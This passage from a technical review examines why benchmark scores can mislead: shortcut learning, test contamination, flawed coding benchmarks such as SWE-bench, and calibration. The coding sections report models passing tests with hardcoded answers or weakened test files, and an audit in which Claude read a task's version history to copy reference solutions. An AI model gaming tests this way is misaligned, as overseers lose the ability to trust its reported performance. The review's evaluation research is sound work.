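and predicts pneumonia when z is positive. Gradient training starts with both weights at zero and repeatedly moves them in the direction that most reduces a loss, here ln(1 + e^(−yz)), where y is +1 for patients with pneumonia and −1 for the rest. The first step raises each weight in proportion to (2p − 1)/2, where p is the share of scans on which that cue is right. That is 0.45 for the marker and 0.35 for anatomy, so the marker takes the lead at once. Training eventually settles where each weight equals ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.94 for the marker and 1.73 for anatomy. Because the marker's weight is larger, z always has the marker's sign, and the model gives the marker's answer on every scan.

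In this example the marker wins because it is more accurate. Another common explanation is that the shortcut is simpler to learn than the real cue. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, show that neither condition is necessary. Take pictures of cows, mostly on grass, and camels, mostly on sand, where the animal's shape is easy to learn and always identifies it. Training can still make the model depend on the background, in two ways:

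- If the background is right for 95% of pictures, its first step is 0.45, nearly as large as the 0.5 for shape. The weight then fades very slowly, because the corrections shrink as the training errors disappear.
- Fitting more pictures by shape takes larger weights. A model that uses the background for most pictures needs shape only for the few exceptions, and gradient training favours solutions with small weights.

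### Early tests that broke the cue

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were simply answering "yes" when the second sentence reused words from the first. MNLI, the standard training set, encouraged this rule, since 2,158 of its examples with complete word overlap supported it and 261 contradicted it. The researchers built a test called HANS from 30 sentence templates. Half of the templates follow the rule or one of two narrower versions of it, and half break it. In one example that breaks it, "The doctors visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctors".

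BERT, then a leading language model, scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS, it scored 95–99% where the shortcut rules gave the right answer and 4–16% where they did not, well below the 50% expected from guessing. Untrained human readers averaged 76% across HANS and did about equally well on both halves, so the difficulty of the sentences doesn't explain BERT's errors. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT got nearly everything right on HANS and its MNLI score did not fall. It still failed completely on some templates they had left out of the added data.

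"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four models of different designs, not successive versions of one. BERT had the highest MNLI score of the four and also did best on average on the HANS examples where the shortcut rules give the wrong answer. HANS therefore exposed a weakness that had not been measured, but gave no sign that the weakness was getting worse.

Data from real hospitals provide a close parallel to the marker example. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of scans showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random scan with pneumonia above a random scan without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

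| Training data | AUC on new scans from the training hospitals | AUC at Indiana University's hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both sets reached an AUC of 0.805 on Mount Sinai scans alone and 0.733 on NIH scans alone, about the same as the single-hospital models. Nearly all of its apparent advantage came from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients, which inflated its overall score. Sorting scans by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861, and a network could tell which of the two hospitals a scan came from more than 99.9% of the time. The combined model did no worse than the others on Indiana scans, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few for a precise comparison.

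Zech and colleagues then varied only how pneumonia cases were divided between the two training hospitals. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the model did about as well at Indiana as on its internal test set. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the model's internal score rose, but its score at Indiana did not. Although the experiment compares training sets rather than successive models, it shows that a change in the data can raise the benchmark score without improving diagnosis.

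### Do higher scores bring more shortcut reliance?

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, provide the clearest early case of absolute decline. They trained networks to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Most of the blond people were women, so the networks could use gender as a shortcut. They measured both average accuracy and worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among groups of test images divided by label and shortcut (blond men, blond women and so on).

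As the network's width increased from 1 to 96, average accuracy improved, but worst-group accuracy fell from 74.4% to below 40%, with the lowest accuracy on blond men. The same pattern appeared in a second task, telling waterbirds from landbirds when the background usually matches the bird. Worst-group accuracy was 73.4% for the best small model and at most 57.6% for models large enough to fit every training example. The data and the test stayed the same, so model size caused the drop.

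Their explanation is that a large model can reach zero training errors by memorizing the exceptions, and training tends to favour solutions that memorize fewer of them. In the hospital example with 10,000 training scans, a model that uses the marker has to memorize 500 exceptions, while one that uses anatomy has to memorize 1,500. A small model cannot memorize the exceptions, so if they carry enough weight in training, it has to use the cue that works for every group.

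This result applies to training that gives rare groups extra weight, as Sagawa and colleagues did. Without that weighting, worst-group accuracy was poor at every model size, so it had little room to fall. In simulations, larger models did better on the worst group when the groups were equal in size or when the shortcut carried less information than the real cue. Discarding most of the common examples also helped. A large model trained on the remaining data, less than 5% of the total, matched a small model trained on all of it in both average and worst-group accuracy.

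However, a model does not always need the shortcut to score well. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. They tested for this by repeating the same training with different random seeds, which determine the starting weights and other random choices. Fifty models trained this way with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, averaged 75.9% on ImageNet, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated ImageNet images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A model's ImageNet score hardly predicted its score on the pixelated images.

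Language models varied even more. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times. All the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their accuracy on sentences with subject and object swapped, like the one about the doctors and the lawyer, ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

Neither study compares successive models, but both affect how to interpret such comparisons. If one version of a model does worse than its predecessor on a stress test, the cause may be the random seed rather than the new method. Two ResNet-50s trained with the same procedure would commonly differ by three points on pixelated images. To show that a method makes models less robust, researchers need several training runs of each version, which is seldom affordable for the largest models. Underspecification also weakens Premise 2 in these cases, since choosing the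 higher-scoring copy selects neither for nor against the shortcut.

### Multimodal models in 2025

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six leading models, including three successive OpenAI models, on medical questions with images. The questions included 175 multiple-choice questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. For 40 questions, the researchers also replaced the image with one showing a different disease from the answer choices, so that disease became the right answer.

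| Condition | GPT-4o | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 questions, with image | 46.3% | 61.7% | 66.3% |
| Same questions, no image (chance is 20%) | 3.4% | 37.7% | 37.7% |
| 40 questions, original image | 36.7% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Same questions, replacement image | 41.7% | 52.5% | 51.7% |

A model that scores well above chance without the image must be using something in the text. When Gu and colleagues replaced all the wrong options with options from other questions, GPT-5's score fell to exactly 20%. This drop is consistent with memorized answers as well as shortcuts, because when the question is only "What is the diagnosis?", a model can recognize it only by its list of options. Guessing without an image also doesn't show that a model ignores the image when it has one.

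The replacement test is a more direct test of shortcut reliance, and GPT-5's score fell 32 points on it while GPT-4o's did not fall. But GPT-4o's score was already low, and GPT-5 was still ahead after the change. The researchers found the replacement images through a web search and checked them by hand, and these images may also have been harder. In one case, an image of a cerebral aneurysm replaced one of a brain malformation, and all five models tested answered "Paget disease", which was neither the old answer nor the new one. A second image of the original disease would have served as a control.

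Gu and colleagues also combine the tests into a robustness score and present it as falling while benchmark scores rise. Applying their formula to their published accuracies gives about 0.95 for GPT-4o, 0.85 for o3 and 0.83 for GPT-5. More than nine-tenths of the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 comes from the no-image and replacement tests, where GPT-4o often refused to answer or began with low accuracy. The formula penalizes only lost accuracy and suspicious gains, so a model that guessed at random would get a perfect 1, and the score cannot support a claim of decline. Gu and colleagues themselves write that performance under the stricter tests improves across generations, though modestly. The newer models did get worse at handling missing images, usually answering where GPT-4o usually declined to give a diagnosis.

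In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) test shortcuts more directly with SpuriVerse, a benchmark they built for vision-language models. They began with 11,225 questions about everyday images that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, and kept those where both GPT-4o and human reviewers attributed the error to a misleading cue, such as an open umbrella on a sunny day. For each question, they generated ten images with the cue and ten without. They kept the question if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate on the images with the cue, which left 124 cues. All 15 models they tested did much worse on the images with these cues than on ordinary questions.

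Yang and colleagues did not set out to compare successive models, but their results allow it:

| Older and newer model | Ordinary questions | Generated images with a misleading cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o3 | 82.7% → 85.5% | 47.0% → 50.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, o4-mini | 73.6% → 82.0% | 23.4% → 51.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.9% → 80.6% | 34.4% → 34.6% |
| LLaVA 1.5, LLaVA 1.6 | 64.0% → 72.6% | 24.6% → 31.5% |

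None of these pairs shows a decline. The gain from GPT-4o to o3 may come from how the questions were selected, because every question began as one that GPT-4o got wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash was one of the three models used to decide which questions to keep, so its result may be too low. Neither problem affects the large gain for o4-mini.

### Passing the tests without solving the task

Coding benchmarks allow a different kind of shortcut, which exploits the scoring rule. A program usually scores an answer by running it on a set of tests. If the task is to compute the number of days in a month and the tests check only three months, code that returns three stored numbers passes. A model that can edit the test files can also pass by weakening them. Reinforcement learning on such tasks rewards these solutions as much as correct ones, because the reward depends only on passing the tests.

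Evaluators can measure shortcut reliance by running hidden tests, which the model has never seen. Suppose an old model passes the visible tests on 60 of 100 tasks and the hidden tests on 55, while a new model passes the visible tests on 80 and the hidden tests on 60. The gap has grown from 5 tasks to 20, so the visible-test score is more inflated, but the new model still solves more tasks. Its performance would have declined in absolute terms only if it had passed the hidden tests on fewer than 55 tasks.

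### When the shortcut also works in use

If the marker stays 95% accurate wherever the model is used, the model that relies on it makes a third as many errors as the one that uses anatomy. The marker also gives more correct diagnoses overall as long as new hospitals supply less than 22% of patients. Under Freiesleben and Grote's definition, the model is robust over the hospitals where the marker works. It seems wrong to call its reliance on the marker a fault in itself, since doctors also use local information, such as how common a disease is where they work.

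A cue can stay accurate and still be useless. In the study by Zech and colleagues, knowing the hospital raised the combined AUC but did not help a doctor at Mount Sinai decide which patients there had pneumonia. Ink around a lesion is similarly unhelpful because it only reflects what doctors already think.

Developers may also not know where the cue stops working. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on confounding factors and failed in new hospitals. They also warn, as Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues do, that good results on outside data do not rule out a shortcut. A developer who knows about the marker can check for it before each installation, but an accuracy figure alone does not show that a check is needed.

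Removing shortcuts can also lower performance on ordinary questions. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on their generated images, its accuracy on cues it had not trained on rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its performance on ordinary questions fell by 14%. An umbrella usually does mean rain, so a model that learns to rely less on such cues loses useful information.

### Scale and varied training data

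Many researchers expect shortcut reliance to shrink as models grow and learn from broader data, because a cue that fails in some of the data is less useful for training. Several results support this. D'Amour and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with BiT, a larger network that Google had first trained on 300 million other images. On ObjectNet's varied scenes, BiT scored 52.0% and ResNet-50 scored 25.9%. On pixelated images, BiT scored 55.5% and ResNet-50 scored 19.7%. BERT did best of the four models tested on HANS and was the only one with extensive pretraining. The results of successive models on SpuriVerse also fit this expectation.

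These comparisons change size and data together, so they can't show which one helps. The evidence on size alone is mixed. On SpuriVerse, the 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 scored higher than the 11-billion version on ordinary questions (78.2% vs. 73.1%) but lower on images with a misleading cue (38.1% vs. 42.6%). This matches the pattern Sagawa and colleagues found, but one pair of models is weak evidence for it.

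*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) notes that more data does not necessarily help in medical imaging either. In the study by Zech and colleagues, adding a second hospital created the shortcut. How people assemble the data also matters. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes using classifiers to test whether a single property, such as sharpness, separates COVID-19 scans from the rest. Sharpness and contrast separated them in a public collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

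*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why variety matters more than quantity. It defines γ as the amount by which the relation between the shortcut and the rest of the data differs across training sources. If γ is zero, telling the shortcut from the real cue can be impossible even with unlimited data. If γ is positive, and under further assumptions about how the sources differ, the amount of data needed grows with 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples the data needed. A model could therefore learn less about pneumonia from a thousand hospitals that use the marker in the same way than from two that use it differently.

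## Benchmark contamination: scores raised by exposure to the test

A model can also answer a test question correctly because its training data included that question or a similar one. Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions, answers or close equivalents in the training data. It is evidence that a score is inflated, but showing that robustness has declined requires separate evidence.

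### Degrees of exposure

The plainest case of contamination is an exact copy of a test question in the training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish its data. They found that the reinforcement learning data contained at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reports scores. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

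Developers usually filter out exact copies, but this doesn't remove paraphrases or equivalents. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists what can remain: rewritten questions, fragments of solutions, online discussions, and synthetic data from other models.

A model can also train on the same kind of task as a benchmark without seeing its test questions, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024) call "training on the test task". Training on thousands of word problems in the style of GSM8K teaches a model arithmetic, but also the phrasing and answer format that GSM8K uses. This is legitimate, since many benchmarks come with a training set for the purpose, but it makes the model's score hard to compare with that of a model without such training.

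Finally, developers can tune against a public leaderboard without training on any test questions, by trying many versions of a model and keeping the one with the highest score. Suppose a developer tests 100 versions, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on 1,319 questions. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 2.8 points above its true accuracy by luck alone.

### The arithmetic of leakage

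Let c be the share of test items that have leaked, a the model's accuracy on clean items and m its accuracy on leaked ones. Then

score = (1 − c) × a + c × m

| | Leaked share (c) | Clean accuracy (a) | Leaked accuracy (m) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20% | 60% | 95% | 67% |
| New model | 50% | 57% | 95% | 76% |

The score rises by 9 points while accuracy on clean items falls by 3. Even this drop is in ordinary accuracy, not robustness. The drop can't be detected from the score alone, because an uncontaminated model with 76% accuracy would get the same score.

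The formula also gives the size of the inflation, c × (m − a), which is 7 points for the old model and 19 for the new one. The inflation shrinks as clean accuracy rises. If clean accuracy is 94% and half the test has leaked, the score is only half a point too high, so a strong model's score can be nearly right even when much of the test has leaked.

Comparing scores on leaked and clean items to measure the effect of leakage assumes that leaked items are no easier than clean ones, and that training on them doesn't help with the rest of the test. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier programming problems were more likely to have equivalents in the training data, so a simple comparison will overstate the effect. Their experiments also suggest that training on leaked items often does help with the rest of the test.

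### Equivalents in the training data

Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a semantic duplicate of a test question if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the question, whatever the wording. To find duplicates, they converted test questions and about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training text into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when two texts have similar meanings. An AI model then judged whether the closest matches were duplicates. They found duplicates for 76% of the problems in a set from CodeForces, a programming competition site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They also ran the filters that several developers use to clean their data, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

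These figures require careful interpretation because the definition of a duplicate is broad. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate is different code that does the same job. Any large collection of code will contain something similar, and a model that learned to flatten lists from such code has learned the skill that the problem tests.

Such training inflates a score if the gain doesn't carry over to other tests of the same ability. To check for this, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in a benchmark, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark.

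| Benchmark | Before | Half with duplicates | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about short stories) | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 28.3% → 29.3% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrased | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1% → 49.3% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points even on questions whose duplicates the model had not seen, but it did not rise on the related benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization. A check for leaks would not flag the half without duplicates, yet its score is just as inflated. However, the related benchmark was so hard that Olmo 3 scored close to the 24% expected from guessing, so a real gain in reasoning might not have shown up there. On MBPP, scores rose more on the related benchmark than on MBPP itself, which looks like a real gain in programming, so the evidence for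 shallow generalization comes mostly from MuSR.

In a further experiment with less contamination, Spiesberger and colleagues replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with duplicates of MuSR questions, four for each question in one half of the set. After ten passes through the data, each of three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than it did when trained on clean data. The researchers call this rate of duplication natural, but they estimated it from another benchmark, MBPP, and found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's own training data. Part of Olmo 3's gap arose because its accuracy fell from 57.4% to 51.0% when it was trained on clean data. The experiment shows that this much contamination can raise scores, but not that any released model's MuSR score is 10 points too high.

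### SWE-bench Verified

The problems in SWE-bench, a 2023 programming benchmark, come from bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. It passes if the changed code succeeds on hidden tests, which check that the bug is fixed and that nothing else has broken. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of progress.

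OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. It had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

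At least 59.4% of the audited problems had serious flaws. In 35.5% of all audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the bug report, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. About 82 problems were flawed, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without such knowledge would be about 84%.

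GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the Django project, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the problem description didn't explicitly request. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the whole six-month gain, although earlier models may have solved some of them too.

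To check other models, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini gave the new code and its line numbers from a problem's ID alone, and Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 could see the reference fix and could have revealed parts of it, so OpenAI used another model to check that it hadn't in the strongest cases. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 problems each model could reproduce, so there is no value of c for the formula.

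Flawed tests lower the score by rejecting correct solutions, while leakage raises it. Leakage helps most on the problems with the worst tests, because when a test requires a function name that isn't in the problem description, remembering the original fix is one of the few ways to pass.

OpenAI concludes that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful gains in real programming ability. Its evidence seems to support the weaker claim that the benchmark can no longer show whether ability has risen. Nothing in the audit suggests that newer models program worse than older ones or that their work is more fragile.

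### SWE-bench Pro and its replacements

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro Public*, top models scored about 23% on it, compared with more than 70% on SWE-bench Verified. When OpenAI questioned models, it found fewer leaks for SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, appeared the next day. Its author had audited 100 random problems with Claude's help and found that the tests were often too lenient. For example, one task is to let users register without an email address, but both of its tests supply one. Incomplete solutions can pass lenient tests, so flawed tests can raise a score as well as lower it.

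Within eight months, the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then ran its own audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents and a researcher, working together, found 27.4% of the tasks broken, and engineers reviewing them separately found 34.1%. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026, a date given in The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

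The engineers' figures allow a rough check on the 80.3%. For 9.4% of tasks, the main fault they found was that the tests checked too little. That leaves about 25% of tasks where the tests or the description were unfair to a correct solution. A model that failed all of these and passed all the others would score about 75%, so the top model must have passed some of the unfair ones. It may have guessed what the tests required or learned it in training.

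A model may also have looked up the answer during the test. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports an audit in which the company Datacurve found that each task's software environment contained the project's full version history, including the reference solution, and that Claude had been reading it. Cleaning the training data can't prevent this, because the leak occurs during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that models copied solutions this way.

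The replacements have not lasted long either. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* shows DeepSWE replacing SWE-bench Pro in June 2026. DeepSWE is Datacurve's own benchmark, with 113 tasks that, Epoch AI notes, its makers wrote from scratch to limit contamination. FrontierCode, from the software company Cognition, took its place in October. Since November, the index has averaged three benchmarks:

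- FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 unpublished tasks, and graders judge whether a project's maintainers would accept the change.
- Terminal-Bench 4.1 has 66 tasks that an agent carries out on a command line.
- SWE-Atlas-QnA has 124 questions about how existing code works.

Artificial Analysis also inspects successful attempts on FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench, and scores an attempt zero if the agent fetched the published solution. On Terminal-Bench, whose tasks and solutions are public, an attempt also scores zero if the agent produced a graded value that it never computed. These checks catch copying better than memorization, because a memorized fix can look the same as one the model worked out.

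### Did Qwen's gains come from memorized problems?

Contamination can also mislead researchers who compare training methods. In 2025, several groups reported that reinforcement learning raised the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5 models even when the rewards were random or wrong. The same training did little for Meta's Llama 3.1. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) considers two explanations. Qwen might have memorized the test problems in pretraining, so that any further training drew out the answers, or it might be so good at mathematics that even training with noisy rewards helped.

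Each model received the first 60% of a problem and was left to continue it. MATH-500 is an old and popular set of competition problems, while the version of LiveMathBench used came out in May 2025, after both models were released.

| | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: reproduced the rest of the problem exactly | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500: gave the correct answer anyway | 53.6% | 2.4% |
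| LiveMathBench: reproduced the rest of the problem exactly | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench: gave the correct answer anyway | 2.0% | 1.0% |

Qwen answered half of the MATH-500 problems even with their endings missing. Mathematical skill alone can't explain this, so Qwen had evidently memorized much of the benchmark.

To test whether contamination also explained the gains, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates long arithmetic expressions from random numbers, which no training data could contain. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these expressions, while random rewards brought no reliable improvement and inverted rewards quickly damaged its ability. They conclude that the earlier gains came from contamination rather than mathematical strength.

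The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The random arithmetic problems are newer than MATH-500, but they are also a different kind of problem, and a training method might help with competition problems but not with long calculations. New competition problems would have been a closer match. Wu and colleagues also identify another cause of the apparent gain. Qwen's base models do much worse when given questions in the standard chat format, and much of the gain only restored the accuracy the model already had without that format.

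Still, the result with correct rewards matters for Premise 2 because it shows that RLVR can improve performance on problems the model cannot have memorized. Contamination therefore doesn't explain all of the gains from reinforcement learning.

### When training on the test barely helps

A benchmark's makers usually divide it into a training split, which developers may use, and a test split, which they should not. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, a paper in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, measured how much a model gains by breaking this rule. Their Oracle Performance Gap (OPG) compares a model trained on the test split with one trained on the training split:

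OPG = (accuracy of test-trained model − accuracy of training-trained model) / accuracy of test-trained model

Both accuracies come from the test split. The table shows the results of reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

| Benchmark | Before | Trained on training split | Trained on test split | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% |
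| DeepScaler (mathematics) | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.66% |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.53% |

With supervised fine-tuning, the gap was between 5% and 36%. Chen and colleagues infer that the training and test splits are so alike that, for models trained with reinforcement learning, doing well on unseen test questions no longer demonstrates generalization.

A gap near zero could also mean that training taught the model a skill that carried over fully to new questions of the same kind. The feedback in reinforcement learning is only whether each attempt was right, which may be too little information for the model to memorize particular answers. Qwen2.5 may also have memorized many of the problems before this training. Chen and colleagues reply that training clearly improved on the original model, but a model that has memorized part of a benchmark can still improve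 on the rest, and Wu and colleagues found memorized MATH problems in this same family. The small gaps that Chen and colleagues report for Llama-3-8B and for other subjects are better evidence that memorization is not the full explanation.

The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is not very informative, because that training evidently harmed the model's performance. After supervised training on the MATH test questions themselves, the model scored 64.2% on MATH, lower than before any training.

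Chen and colleagues also looked for an absolute decline. They trained models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five sets of problems, each less similar to the training problems than the last. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.25 points higher than the original model on the most similar set and 2.5 points lower on the least similar. A smaller model gained 2.25 points and lost 3.75 on the same two sets. This is the pattern Premise 2 requires, but each set had only 80 problems, so the losses amount to two or three problems. The steady fall in the gains is more convincing than the losses on the least similar set.

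### How researchers detect contamination

| Method | What it misses | What can cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for text that overlaps with the test | Paraphrases, and any model whose training data are secret | Stock phrases and widely quoted passages |
| Give the model part of a question and see whether it completes the rest | Answers learned without the exact wording | Questions with predictable endings |
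| Compare questions from before and after the model's training | Recent questions that closely resemble old ones | Recent questions that are harder |
| Write a new test to match the old one | Gains from practice on the same kind of task | New questions that are harder |

Overlap searches depend on exact wording. One common filter, first used for GPT-3, looks for runs of 13 words that also occur in the test. When Spiesberger and colleagues tried it on their semantic duplicates, it caught 6.1% for CodeForces and 0.1% for MBPP. Searching by meaning finds more, but it requires access to the data and a judgement about what counts as equivalent.

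Completion tests, which ask a model to fill in the missing part of a benchmark question, require access only to the model. But the missing part is easier to guess when researchers remove less of the question. Wu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 on the 30 problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition held months after the model's release. The model completed three problems exactly when given 80% of each one, and none when given 60%.

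Researchers can check for contamination by running the same test on older and newer questions. Given 60% of the text of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest for 6 of the 30 problems from AIME 2024 and none from AIME 2025. Thirty questions a year is a small sample, and if researchers compare accuracy instead of completions, a harder competition can make it look as if the previous year's questions leaked. Another check is to test altered versions of known problems, but those results also depend on how well the model handles the alteration.

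### Newly written tests and the question of difficulty

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built GSM1k, the best-known newly written test, to match GSM8K (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). People wrote 2,108 problems without using language models, and 1,205 remained after checks on the answers and the size of the numbers. Zhang and colleagues then tested leading models on both GSM1k and GSM8K.

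Some models scored up to 8% worse on the new problems than on GSM8K. The Phi and Mistral families did worse at almost every size. So did several little-known models that ranked near the top of a public leaderboard, as would be expected if they had been tuned to it. Models that were more likely to generate the text of GSM8K also tended to have larger drops, but this explained only about a third of the variation (r² = 0.36), so memorization was probably one of several causes.

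Scores may also drop on new questions simply because the questions are harder. This was a good explanation for ImageNet-V2, where Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to harder images. Zhang and colleagues worked harder than most to rule it out for GSM1k. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new set was if anything slightly easier. Other people, asked to pick the one new problem out of five, were right 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

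Few fresh tests come with such checks, and without them a drop in scores is hard to interpret. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives scores for the same models on the old and new versions of its benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. Cognition deliberately made the new tasks larger and the grading stricter, and harder tasks can reveal differences between models that easier ones did not, so SWE-2's larger drop is not clear evidence that its developers had tuned it to the old version.

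The frontier models that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024 all did about as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K. Phi-2 dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems. Small gaps don't prove that a model never saw the test. In the Mistral family, only the largest model showed no sign of overfitting, and it would be odd if its developers had cleaned the data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a sufficiently strong model can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones. This fits the formula, in which inflation disappears as clean accuracy approaches accuracy on leaked items. A small gap on an easy test is therefore weak evidence of a small gap on a harder one, where the same model's clean accuracy is lower and leaked answers add more to its score.

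## Calibration: whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy

Because exact-match scoring ignores confidence, a new model can score higher than its predecessor while giving less warning of its mistakes. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

so that of 100 answers given with 80% confidence, about 80 are right.

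A model can be calibrated without being accurate or having any discrimination, which is how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that is right on 60% of questions and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong. A hospital that sends a model's low-confidence diagnoses to a doctor needs discrimination to pick out the diagnoses most likely to be wrong, and calibration to know how many errors to expect among the rest.

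### How a language model expresses confidence

An image classifier gives each category a probability, and researchers usually take the largest one as its confidence. A language model's confidence can be measured in several ways, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that these measures are not interchangeable.

One measure of a model's confidence in an answer is the probability it assigns to that answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). Long answers get small products, so researchers often take the T-th root for an answer of T tokens. They can also ask the model to state a percentage, or ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Hedges such as "probably" and refusals to answer also indicate confidence, but someone has to convert them into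 numbers before measuring calibration. Users normally see only the text, so well-calibrated token probabilities don't help them if the stated percentages are poorly calibrated.

The choice of confidence signal can greatly change a model's measured calibration. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested one 8-billion-parameter model on a set of science questions and reported calibration errors from 0.32 to 0.58, depending on the signal.

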